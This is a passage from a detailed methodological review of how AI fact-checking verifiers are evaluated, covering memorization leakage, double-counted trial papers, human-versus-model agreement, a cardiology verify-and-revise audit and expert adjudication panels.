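MiniCheck's record elsewhere suggests that many of its extra flags were false alarms. On a standard test, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, is 77.4%. If both success rates were 77.4% on the Reddit claims, MiniCheck would wrongly flag 22.6% of supported claims, and it would flag 28.8% of all claims, as it did, if about 11% were actually unsupported. That 11% is close to GPT-4o-mini's figure, but the match may be a coincidence, since nobody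 measured MiniCheck's error rates on these claims.

Comparisons between topics may be more reliable than the rates themselves. The unsupported rate for claims about finance was 37.5% under one verifier and 13.5% under the other, but it was the highest of any topic under both.

### When the verifier already knows the answer

A verifier that relies on what it learned in training can mark a true claim as supported even when the sources contain no evidence for it. This error matters a great deal here because it hides correct but unsupported claims.

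A model can reach a verdict on a claim without seeing any evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) gave 500 claims and no documents to a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of them and reached a verdict on the other 265. They had told it to use its internal knowledge, so the result doesn't show that it would ignore documents it was given. Its verdicts were also a poor substitute for checking, since they and the verdicts of a system that had evidence agreed on only 31.2% of claims.

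In a second experiment, Bakke and Heggelund had the model write an imaginary fact-checking article about each claim, which their system then used to search for real evidence. Some articles argued for the claim, some against it, and some gave both sides. Any two of the searches shared only about half their documents, yet the final verdicts stayed much the same. Either the different documents supported the same conclusions, or the verdicts didn't depend much on the documents.

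*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a more direct test for memory. A model judged 2,554 real-world claims without being shown any evidence, once as written and once with placeholders instead of names. It labeled 42.1% of the supported claims true with the names and 13.1% without them. Removing names also makes claims harder to judge, but a comparison model with nothing to recall became more likely to accept claims when the names were removed.

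#### Swapping the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model's memory conflicts with the reference. The researchers replaced the correct answers in four sets of questions with wrong ones, then asked 13 models to grade answers strictly against the replacements. For example, if the reference named Joyce John II as the best goalkeeper instead of Gianluigi Buffon, the models should accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Buffon".

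On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance. With more plausible replacements, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Most of the drop came from rejecting answers that matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was a wrong answer the judge had given. This is good evidence that the cause was memory rather than confusion about the task.

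Newer models seem much better at this. GPT-5's score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the random science replacements. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering scored 85.2%, against 49.3% for the ordinary version. Size alone didn't reliably help, and neither worked examples nor more detailed instructions fixed the problem in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

The same conflict could affect a verifier that has learned the current advice on peanuts but must check claims against the guideline from 2000. It might reject the guideline's own advice and accept the new advice, which contradicts the guideline, because the new advice is correct for infants.

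#### Removing the evidence

Other experiments remove the evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had verifiers judge a claim and cite the sentences they relied on. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, for four rounds. A verifier that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once nothing relevant is left. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each verifier retained, so lower is better.

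| Verifier | Wikipedia claims, after 1 deletion | Wikipedia claims, after 4 | Science claims, after 1 deletion | Science claims, after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% | 37% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% | 24% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 32% | 52% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | 89% | 89% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 1% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

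The figures after one deletion probably overstate the role of memory, because another sentence in the document may support the same claim. That explanation is weaker after four deletions, when GPT-4o-mini still kept 22% of its accuracy on claims about Wikipedia but only 1% on claims about research abstracts. Perhaps it has memorized much of Wikipedia and little about individual studies. If so, when the source supports neither, a verifier is more likely to accept well-known medical advice than an obscure dose adjustment.

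Ordinary training, in which the evidence was always present, raised Llama's accuracy on Wikipedia claims from 83.1% to 96.2%, but afterward its verdicts hardly changed when the evidence was removed. Deng and colleagues then trained it on each claim both with and without the evidence, teaching it to abstain when the evidence was missing. Its accuracy was 95.7%, and it nearly always changed its verdict when the evidence was removed. A high score on a standard test therefore doesn't show that a verifier is using the evidence.

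On climate claims, the verifier was less accurate with this training (74.9%) than with ordinary training (84.5%). Deng and colleagues also left out claims whose references lacked enough evidence from the start, so their results don't show how well the trained verifier handles such claims.

#### True statements about the wrong patient

*MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) tests medical statements that are correct but unsupported. Qu and Färber built statements about patients from 2,015 hospital admissions and labeled each one for medical truth and for support in the patient's record. For example, one patient took omeprazole and pantoprazole for acid reflux. The statement that aluminum hydroxide, an antacid, may treat reflux is true but unsupported, because her record didn't mention that drug.

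This kind of evaluation is supposed to find statements that are true but unsupported. GPT-4o mislabeled 46.7% of them as true and supported, and GPT-5 mislabeled 19.3%. For 13 open models that Qu and Färber had trained on the task, the rate ranged from about 20% to 41%.

Memory may not explain all of these mistakes. Qu and Färber suggest that models treat drugs of the same class as interchangeable, and the patient with reflux had tried Tums, a different antacid. Both GPT models also chose the right one of four labels for fewer than half of all statements, so they may not have understood the labels well.

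### Two papers from one trial

A verifier can also read the evidence correctly but give it too much weight. A single medical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and a later analysis of a subgroup. If both papers support a claim, the evidence still comes from one trial.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verifiers allow for this. One claim they were given to check was that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent. The verifier first received the main report of a trial called STRIVE. It then received either a later analysis of the same trial or independent confirmation in the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

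When asked directly which paper came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 was right in 10 out of 10 attempts for each of three claims. But when asked to weigh the evidence, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in 5 out of 5 attempts for each claim. It discounted exact copies of a passage every time, so apparently a new title and analysis were enough for it to count the same evidence again.

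Krishna and colleagues then labeled each paper with its trial and told the verifier to combine papers from the same trial. On two further claims, GPT-5.5's mistakes fell from 4 out of 5 attempts to none, and it still gave credit to the independent trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, still made the mistake every time. The study covers only 14 hand-picked sets of evidence, and repeated attempts at the same question show how consistent a model is, not how common the problem is.

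The mistake matters for any system that counts sources, even though it doesn't make an unsupported claim supported. TGComplete's score, for example, rises with the number of articles in which two things appear together. Under a rule that a medical claim needs two sources, STRIVE would count as both.

### Do people do better?

Evaluators usually measure a verifier against human judgment, which has its own errors. The largest comparison here comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual set of shared tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs for search systems. In 2024, 45 systems answered questions that people had typed into Bing and cited passages to support their answers. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared human assessors with GPT-4o on nearly 11,000 pairs of a sentence and the first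 passage it cited. Both judged whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support.

When the assessors worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. The totals for each label imply a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support for 18% of the sentences, compared with 35% for the assessors.

Other assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The label may have helped them notice things, or they may have tended to accept it. They also worked on different questions, which could explain part of the rise.

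Agreement was much better for ranking systems. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, was above 0.79. If there are no ties, this means that GPT-4o and the assessors ordered about nine in ten pairs of systems the same way. A verifier can therefore be good enough to pick the better of two systems but still be unreliable about a particular sentence or the overall rate of support.

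Thakur and colleagues also gave 537 of the disagreements to another person, who hadn't seen either label. Among those the original assessor had judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Some assessors had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, one found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit because a passage was on the same theme.

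Thakur and colleagues suspect that human assessors also sometimes relied on what they already knew. One marked a sentence about Taylor Swift and the singer Harry Styles as fully supported, although the cited passage didn't support it.

The recheck doesn't prove that GPT-4o is better than people overall, because it covered only disagreements and relied on one person. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, also tended to agree with GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.60 on the disagreements judged from scratch. But the independent person's kappa with GPT-4o was only 0.29, and both models chose "partial support" about half the time, so some of the agreement between the models probably reflects shared tendencies.

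In another comparison, reported in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with people on 86.7% of labels, but kappa was only 0.50.

#### Twenty clinical claims

Automatic verdicts looked much more reliable in a small health study. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, asked three pharmacists and two models to judge 20 clinical claims, 10 true and 10 false. GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, agreed on 19 and wrongly rejected a claim that the antihistamine chlorphenamine can relieve allergy symptoms in children as young as one month.

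The models had no guideline or other text to check against, so the study measures knowledge of medicine, not the ability to judge support. GPT-4o's perfect score is compatible with its poor result in MediEval, because the more medicine a model knows, the more true claims it could approve without evidence. The test also had only twenty claims, and a verifier that is wrong 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting them all right.

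Ryan and colleagues also had the models check GPT-4o's advice to a woman who might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can seriously harm a fetus. The pharmacists found 16 claims, 13 true and 3 only mostly true. Both models split the advice into 13 claims and called all of them true. The reported agreement was 86%, but a reviewer who marked everything true without reading it would have agreed with the pharmacists on 81% of their claims.

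The pharmacists raised an important objection, which was that the woman should stop the drug without waiting for a test. Part of the advice told her to stop after a positive test, while the conclusion told her to stop immediately. GPT-4o missed this inconsistency even when asked to check its own answer for contradictions.

### Checking the verifier

These results justify using a verifier that didn't write the answer and, where possible, a second one from a different developer. In Kang and colleagues' study, a different model found no support for most of the facts that TGComplete had accepted. A second verifier is most useful for finding claims that need a closer look, but it can't replace human checks because two models can make the same mistake.

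People should check a random sample of each label, including claims that every verifier passed. Evaluators often review only the flags, which reveals false alarms but not misses. The Reddit audit shows how a fuller check could work. Suppose people examined a sample from each cell of the table above and found these shares to be really unsupported:

| Verifiers' verdicts | Share of all claims | Really unsupported (hypothetical) | Contribution to the total |
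|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 8.7% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| Only MiniCheck flagged | 20.1% | 25% | 5.0 points |
| Only GPT-4o-mini flagged | 2.3% | 50% | 1.2 points |
| Both passed | 68.9% | 3% | 2.1 points |

The estimated rate would be about 15%, which matches neither verifier's rate. The last row needs a large sample, because each percentage point of misses there adds 0.7 points to the total. At least two people should judge each claim, since even a careful reader can overlook a sentence in the middle of a passage. They shouldn't see the verifiers' labels beforehand.

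Evaluators can easily test for leakage by rerunning the verifier on some supported claims with the supporting text removed or replaced by an unrelated passage. If a claim still passes, the verifier may be relying on memory. For medical evidence, evaluators should also group papers by trial before counting sources, using registration numbers where the papers give them. They should report the verifier's error rates alongside the rate of support, measured on the same kind of claims and references, because a false-alarm rate from encyclopedia articles may not hold for a cardiology guideline.

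## What did a full audit of flagged claims in cardiology find?

Masimov and colleagues checked by hand all 606 flags that their cardiology verifier raised on its first pass and sorted them by cause. One category covers correct claims that the guideline doesn't contain. They also followed each flagged claim as the system tried to fix it, because a wrong flag can do more damage in a system that rewrites answers than in one that only scores them.

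### Systems that check and rewrite

A *verify-and-revise* system writes an answer, looks for evidence about it, and rewrites whatever the evidence seems to contradict. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one. A language model writes questions about a passage, and a program runs each question as a Google search. The model then compares the best result with the passage and edits the passage if they disagree. In one of the worked examples that guide the model, the passage says that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The search finds an article that gives about two hours, based on a small study, so the model changes the number.

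Gao and colleagues note that an editor could get a perfect support score for any passage by replacing it with a retrieved document. They therefore also score *preservation*, which is high only if the revision keeps the original's intent and changes few characters. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, uses their results to compare two editors given the same evidence. On one set of questions, an older editor called EFEC raised the support score by 12.9 points but fully kept the intent of only 16.0% of passages, while RARR raised it by 8.0 points and fully kept the intent of 90.0%.

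### The questions and the system

Masimov and colleagues used European Society of Cardiology guidelines on heart valve disease (2025), atrial fibrillation (2024), cardiomyopathies (2023) and prevention (2021). Half of their 160 questions concern the valve guideline. A hundred describe patients based on published case reports and ask how the guideline applies. The other 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, drafted the questions, and an internist with more than ten years' experience approved them all after correcting 40.

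The system answers each question in five stages:

1. GPT-5.4 writes six or seven sentences from memory. Its instructions ask for specific thresholds and forbid hedging.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, splits the answer into claims and tags each one as a statement about the guideline or about the patient.
3. A search finds five guideline passages for each claim about the guideline.
4. GPT-4.1-mini reads those passages and labels the claim *supported*, *refuted* or *unverifiable*.
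5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims. The system then splits and checks the new version, for up to three rounds of correction.

The system flags only refuted claims. It leaves unverifiable claims in the answer, unlike TGComplete, which rejects a fact if it can't find enough support.

Masimov and colleagues tried four retrieval setups and ran each three times on every question, 1,920 runs in total. In each round, all four setups checked the same draft, so differences between their first verdicts come mainly from the passages they found. The table shows how many first-pass flags were on claims that really contradicted the guideline.

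| Passages searched | Flags | Really contradicted the guideline | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 525 larger chunks | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| 1,035 smaller chunks | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Smaller chunks, correct guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Smaller chunks, correct guideline and section only | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

The last setup did best, but a gap of six points on about 150 flags could easily be due to chance. That setup also requires knowing which section a question came from.

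### The 606 flags

Many flags were repeats, because the same claim could come up in several runs and setups. After grouping these, Masimov and colleagues had 160 distinct claims. There were also 160 questions, but this is a coincidence.

| Class | Meaning | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier error | The claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
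| Cross-source | Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 | 18 |
| Version mismatch | The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 8 |

Of the flags, 46.9% were true hallucinations, so an evaluator who trusted the verifier would have reported about twice as many as there were. "Hallucination" here means a contradiction of the European guideline, so advice that follows a conflicting American guideline could count, even if good evidence supports it.

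Most of the hallucinations were nearly correct. Of the 59 distinct ones, 25 had a wrong number and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it didn't contain.

The cross-source class is the closest match to claims that are correct but unsupported. The verifier should have marked these claims unverifiable, because the guideline didn't contradict them. When Masimov and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, judge the same claims with the same passages, it marked only 27 of the 50 cross-source flags unverifiable. It marked 21 refuted and 2 supported.

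Whether a cross-source claim was flagged often depended on the search setup. Only 3 of the 18 distinct cross-source claims were flagged by all four setups, compared with 31 of the 59 hallucinations. A claim that only one setup flags is therefore worth checking again before anyone rewrites it.

The problem can be much worse with a poorly chosen reference. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, checked models' answers against scientific databases. The verifier flagged 116 answers about the band gap, which affects how well a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The database held theoretical values from a method known to underestimate the band gap. When Polat and colleagues accepted either kind of value, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero.

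### Who assigned the labels?

According to the paper's list of contributions, Rufana Baghirli, a co-author at a German hospital, did the clinical work. She approved the questions, confirmed the hallucination labels and did the blind review described below. Ilkin Masimov, a computer scientist, apparently did most of the initial labeling.

Baghirli reviewed the 62 distinct claims first labeled as true hallucinations. She confirmed 59 and moved three to the cross-source class. Without a clinician's review, those three, a sixth of that class, would have counted as model errors. The paper doesn't explain which outside sources could establish that a cross-source claim is correct, or report a clinician's review of the other 15 claims in that class.

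This review could only lower the number of hallucinations. Nobody reports a similar review of the 98 claims in the other classes, where a clinician might have found hallucinations that the first labeler missed. Some may be among the 235 flags labeled as verifier errors, because GPT-5.4 also refuted the claim in 113 of them. Masimov and colleagues suggest re-examining these flags. If all 113 labels were wrong, precision would be about 66% instead of 47%. That is an extreme case, since two models from one company can easily misread a passage in the same way.

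Requiring both models to refute a claim would have left 383 flags, 61% of them true hallucinations. It would have removed 29 of the 50 cross-source flags but would also have missed 50 of the 284 hallucinations.

### What rewriting did to the claims

Masimov and colleagues then recorded what became of each distinct claim.

| Outcome | True hallucination (59) | Verifier error (75) | Cross-source (18) | Version mismatch (8) |
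|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Made wrong by rewriting | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Different outcomes in different runs or setups | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Rewriting fixed almost two-thirds of the hallucinations, but it also weakened 11 of the 18 cross-source claims until the verifier no longer flagged them. Masimov and colleagues call this safe but say it erodes content. It isn't always safe. Suppose a draft correctly says that patients on the heart drug amiodarone need thyroid tests every six months, and the retrieved passages mention only a test before treatment. If the verifier flags the claim, the rewritten answer might say that thyroid tests "may be appropriate", which isn't false but leaves out when the patient should be tested.

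A preservation score like the one Gao and colleagues use would detect some of this loss. Masimov and colleagues prompt the model to keep everything except the refuted claims when it rewrites, but they don't score how much of the original content remains.

The 15 correct claims that became errors are more worrying. The guideline agreed with the draft on each of them, but the verifier flagged them anyway and GPT-5.4 replaced them with wrong ones. Masimov and colleagues say the rewriting prompt lists each refuted claim with the verifier's reason in one short sentence, but they don't mention including the guideline passages. If the prompt left them out, GPT-5.4 had no way to notice that the verifier had misread the guideline.

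The verifier still flagged 76 claims in the final answers as refuted, of which 49 were errors and 27 had been correct all along. Of the 49 errors, 26 were hallucinations that the system had failed to fix, and correction caused 17 (35%). Another three followed a different edition of the guideline, and three were new errors. The 35% applies only to errors that the verifier flagged in the final answers. Correction probably caused a much smaller share of all remaining errors, because the verifier also missed many errors in the original drafts.

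### A blind check of accepted claims

To estimate how many errors the verifier missed, Masimov and colleagues drew 300 claims that it had marked as supported. GPT-5.4 agreed with 289 of these verdicts and disputed 11. Baghirli then reviewed all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. She found 3 errors among the 11 and 2 among the 89.

The simple error rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%. But disputed claims made up 11% of the claims she reviewed and only 3.7% of the 300, so the simple rate gives them about three times their proper weight. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of the 300:

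289/300 × 2/89 + 11/300 × 3/11 = 2.2% + 1.0% = 3.2%.

Masimov and colleagues write that a simple average would overstate the rate "roughly threefold", but 5% is only about 1.6 times 3.2%. A larger problem is that the estimate is based on five errors, two of which were the same mistake in different answers (a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%.

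All five errors were small departures from the guideline, such as a blood pressure target that excluded 130 when the guideline's range included it. Such errors can still change a treatment decision.

The disputed claims were wrong about 12 times as often as the others (27.3% compared with 2.2%), so having a clinician review them is a good use of time. But reviewing only the disputed claims would have missed two of the five errors. GPT-5.4 may have disputed so few claims partly because it had also written the drafts.

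Baghirli judged whether the claims were clinically correct, not whether the retrieved passages supported them. A true claim that the verifier had accepted from memory would therefore count as a success. The check provides little information about how often the verifier wrongly judged that a passage supported a claim.

### Were the final answers better?

Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, and that the system reduced hallucinated content by "roughly an order of magnitude". Both statements are too favorable. The tenfold reduction compares 284 flagged claims with 32 answers, but those answers contained 49 genuine errors, so the reduction in claims is about sixfold.

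The 1.7% also leaves out errors that the verifier passed. Masimov and colleagues apply the 3.2% miss rate to 14,274 accepted claims and estimate 452 such errors, or about one for every four answers. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from 95 to 963.

To judge whether revision helps, an evaluator has to count both the errors it fixes and the errors it introduces. Huang defines the *repair rate* as the share of wrong answers that an intervention makes right, and the *harm rate* as the share of right answers that it makes wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that when most answers start out correct, even a small harm rate can offset the gains from a much higher repair rate. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims are correct. If revision corrects 60% of the wrong claims and makes 3% of the correct ones wrong, it fixes 30 errors but introduces about 29 new ones.

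Polat and colleagues break the net effect down further:

reduction in error rate = e × d × r − (1 − e) × f × b.

Here e is the share of claims that are wrong at the start, d is the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags, and r is the share of flagged wrong claims that rewriting repairs. Similarly, f is the share of correct claims that the verifier flags, and b is the share of flagged correct claims that rewriting breaks. In their own tests, rewriting repaired between 80% and 97% of flagged errors, because the system gave the model the correct value from the database. The share of errors that the system flagged varied far more, from 19% to 94%, so it largely determined how much the answers improved.

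The cardiology figures allow a rough estimate with the same formula. Adding the 284 flagged hallucinations to the estimated 452 missed errors gives 736 wrong claims out of 14,880, so e is about 4.9% and d about 39%. From the table of outcomes, r is 38 out of 59, or 64%, and b is 15 out of the 93 verifier-error and cross-source claims, or 16%. The verifier wrongly flagged 285 of about 14,100 correct claims, which makes f about 2%. The formula then gives

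0.049 × 0.39 × 0.64 − 0.951 × 0.02 × 0.16 ≈ 0.012 − 0.003 = 0.009.

By this estimate, the error rate fell from about 4.9% to 4.0%. Counting weakened hallucinations as repaired would lower it to about 3.8%. The estimate applies rates for distinct claims to repeated flags, and it depends on the 3.2% figure, which is very uncertain. Still, the system probably did more good than harm, though the improvement was much smaller than tenfold.

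Better detection would help most, but the study's evidence on how to achieve it is hard to interpret. A single run flagged 36–41% of the 59 confirmed hallucinations and three runs together flagged 71–80%, so Masimov and colleagues recommend running the system three times. However, each run seems to have started with a newly written draft. If the second draft didn't repeat a mistake from the first, the verifier couldn't flag it in that run, but it still counts as a miss. Running the verifier three times on a single draft would show how much repeating the verification helps.

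### The claims nobody reviewed

The audit covered claims marked refuted and the blind check covered claims marked supported, but nobody reviewed the claims marked unverifiable, where most correct but unsupported statements should be. The 50 cross-source flags include only claims that the verifier wrongly marked refuted.

The audit's figure of about 8% is the cross-source share of refuted claims, so it doesn't show what share of all unsupported claims are correct. The share among unverifiable claims, which weren't audited, could be far higher. Masimov and colleagues don't report how many claims were unverifiable. In Saeed and Razniewski's check of encyclopedia articles, claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted outnumbered contradicted ones by about 25 to 1. The ratio for cardiology answers is probably different, but unverifiable claims could easily outnumber the audited ones.

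The omission may also affect the estimate of missed errors. When Masimov and colleagues compare the two verifiers, they count unverifiable claims as accepted. If the 14,274 accepted claims include unverifiable ones, the estimate of 452 missed errors applies an error rate measured on supported claims to unverifiable claims, which are probably less accurate.

Some of the unverifiable claims could matter a great deal to a patient. In answers about individual cases, the system automatically labels any statement about the patient unverifiable, including inferences. For example, an answer might correctly state the guideline's threshold for valve surgery but wrongly conclude that the patient doesn't meet it. The verifier would check the threshold but not the conclusion, which the patient would act on.

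Masimov and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could draw a random sample of unverifiable claims, separate the ones about patients, and ask clinicians whether each claim is correct and whether any part of the guideline supports it. This would show how many correct claims lacked support because the guideline didn't cover them and how many because the search missed the right passage.

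### The oncology study behind it

The cardiology system follows a design that Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) tested on cancer guidelines in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. Their system retrieves guideline passages before writing the first draft. It also checks statements about a patient against the details in the question, which avoids part of the gap in the cardiology system. But its only verdicts are TRUE and FALSE, so it has no label for claims the guideline doesn't address.

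People checked the system's verdicts on all 1,825 claims in its answers to 215 questions, including the claims it passed, so the study could measure missed errors directly.

| Questions | Flags that were right | Errors flagged | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (50), used to tune the system | 66% | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 100% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
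| Real cases from a hospital tumor board (40) | 85% | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 86% | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

These flags were right far more often than the cardiology flags, but there were few of them. In the second set, only 7 of the 60 answers contained a flagged claim, so the perfect score is based on only a few verdicts. The first drafts had also drawn on the guidelines, whereas the cardiology drafts came from memory.

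Four physicians rated the second set without seeing each other's labels, and a fifth settled ties. All four agreed in 85% of cases, but kappa was 0.16, which Vladika and colleagues attribute to nearly all the verdicts being "correct". The cardiology study has no comparable figure, because one clinician did all the medical review. OpenAI models also produced all of its drafts and verdicts, so its error rates may not apply to other companies' models.

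Both versions of the oncology study report harm from correction, although Masimov and colleagues state that the study didn't measure it. The 2025 preprint gives the share of answers that got worse and the share of wrongly flagged facts that rewriting made false. On the prostate questions, the second share was zero for GPT-4o, 30% for Google's Gemma 3, 44% for its medical version, MedGemma, and 50% for Llama 3. The 2026 version also reports that, of the facts GPT-4o wrongly flagged in the tumor board cases, rewriting made 17% false.

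## How do expert panels settle disputed claims?

In the cardiology audit, one clinician did all the medical review, so we cannot tell how often a colleague would have disagreed with her. In other studies, several experts label each claim, and they settle differences through a procedure called *adjudication*. Evaluators then treat the settled label as the right answer, so a mistake by the panel can make a correct statement look false or a good verifier look unreliable.

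### What to ask the experts

The experts' form should ask separately whether a reference supports a claim and whether the claim is true. Suppose it asks only whether a claim is "correct", and the claim is that long-term use of metformin can lower vitamin B12, which the reference guideline doesn't mention. One expert searches the guideline, finds nothing and answers no. Another knows about the effect from practice and answers yes. They have read the question differently rather than disagreed about medicine, so a third expert's vote would only show how most of them read it.

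Separate questions don't fully solve the problem, because an expert who knows that a claim is true may see support for it where there is none. That mistake is harder to make when experts have to give the supporting passage. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators recorded the web address and passage behind each judgment. A program combined their labels, which settled 98% of the claims, and two more people discussed the rest. Another two people later relabeled 50 claims using the recorded passages, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. This suggests that people interpret the passages similarly, but it doesn't show whether they would have found the same ones.

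### Designing the panel

If only one expert labels a claim, nobody will notice a mistake. Two experts can reveal a disagreement, but neither label will have a majority. Three experts always produce a majority when there are two labels, but with three labels they may each choose a different one. That seems to be uncommon. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023), annotators labeled sentences as supported, partially supported or not supported by a set of documents. They all agreed on 70% of the examples, two of them agreed on about 26%, and only 3.4% had no majority.

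Experts who can see a model's verdict may defer to it. In the TREC comparison, assessors who had seen GPT-4o's label agreed with it more often than those who hadn't. Experts may also defer to each other, especially if one is senior, and a company's reputation may affect how they rate its model. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, guarded against these influences by hiding each other's judgments, the automated scores, the reference labels and the model names from its two experts. The study also measured their agreement before a third expert settled the uncertain cases. Agreement measured afterward would have been close to perfect, whatever the experts had first thought.

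Experts judging whether a reference supports a claim should consult only that reference, since other sources would bring in outside knowledge. They need the wider literature to judge whether the claim is true, or they will only repeat the support check.

Panels commonly settle a remaining disagreement by a vote, a senior expert's decision, or discussion. A vote is quick and gives nobody extra influence, but it ignores the reasons behind each label. A senior expert can weigh those reasons, but then one person's habits affect every difficult case. Discussion lets an expert point out a sentence that the others missed, though it takes longer and can favor whoever argues most confidently. Many studies use a vote for most claims and save the slower methods for the rest.

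### VeriFact: three clinicians per claim

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) used this kind of staged procedure on a large scale to test VeriFact, a system that checks statements about a patient against the notes in the patient's medical record. They selected 100 patients from a Boston hospital's intensive-care database and collected two summaries of each hospital stay, one by a doctor and one by the language model Llama 3.1. They divided the summaries into 4,182 sentences and, separately, into 9,108 shorter claims.

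Three clinicians, from a group of 25, labeled each of these 13,290 statements. They could search all of the patient's notes except the final discharge summary. They saw one statement at a time and didn't know whether a doctor or a model had written it. There were three labels:

- *Supported*: the notes fully support the statement.
- *Not supported*: the notes contradict the statement or support only part of it.
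- *Not addressed*: the notes don't mention it.

If at least two clinicians chose the same label, that label became final. For the 478 statements (3.6%) with a three-way split, two more clinicians each chose a label. If these two disagreed, they discussed the statement, and another physician joined them to break ties.

The table shows how often two clinicians gave a statement the same label. Each of the last three columns covers only statements that at least one clinician gave that column's label.

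| Statements | All | Any "supported" | Any "not supported" | Any "not addressed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries, claims | 88.5% | 88.7% | 34.0% | 31.1% |
| Model's summaries, sentences | 84.7% | 84.9% | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| Doctors' summaries, claims | 73.3% | 75.5% | 33.2% | 45.7% |
| Doctors' summaries, sentences | 66.6% | 65.8% | 32.1% | 50.7% |

Clinicians disagreed most over "not supported" overall, although they disagreed about as much over "not addressed" for the model's summaries. Part of the drop comes from how the columns are defined, because choosing statements that at least one person gave an uncommon label selects many of the disagreements. But the figures are still very low. When clinicians split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, giving 33% agreement, and every figure in the "not supported" column is close to that. Combined with the 478 three-way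 splits, these figures imply that all three clinicians chose "not supported" for only about 4–8% of the 3,402 statements that any of them had labeled that way.

The labels "not supported" and "not addressed" are hard to tell apart. In a sample report from VeriFact, one claim was that the patient had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The notes described extensive heart problems but not that one. VeriFact labeled the claim "not supported", with the explanation that the notes didn't mention cardiomyopathy, which is the definition of "not addressed". A clinician could reasonably choose either label. An evaluator who needs to know whether a reference contradicts a claim or doesn't address it should therefore expect experts to disagree often, and should give partial support its own label.

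#### The weakness of a majority vote

The staged procedure also has a weakness that the agreement figures don't show. A two-to-one vote was final, even if the outvoted clinician had found a sentence that the other two had missed. Suppose each clinician has a 40% chance of finding a supporting sentence in a long record. The chance that at least two of the three find it is about 35%, which is lower than the chance for a single clinician. The chance that at least one finds it is 78%. For the support question, it would be better to let any clinician who finds a passage show it to the others before they vote.

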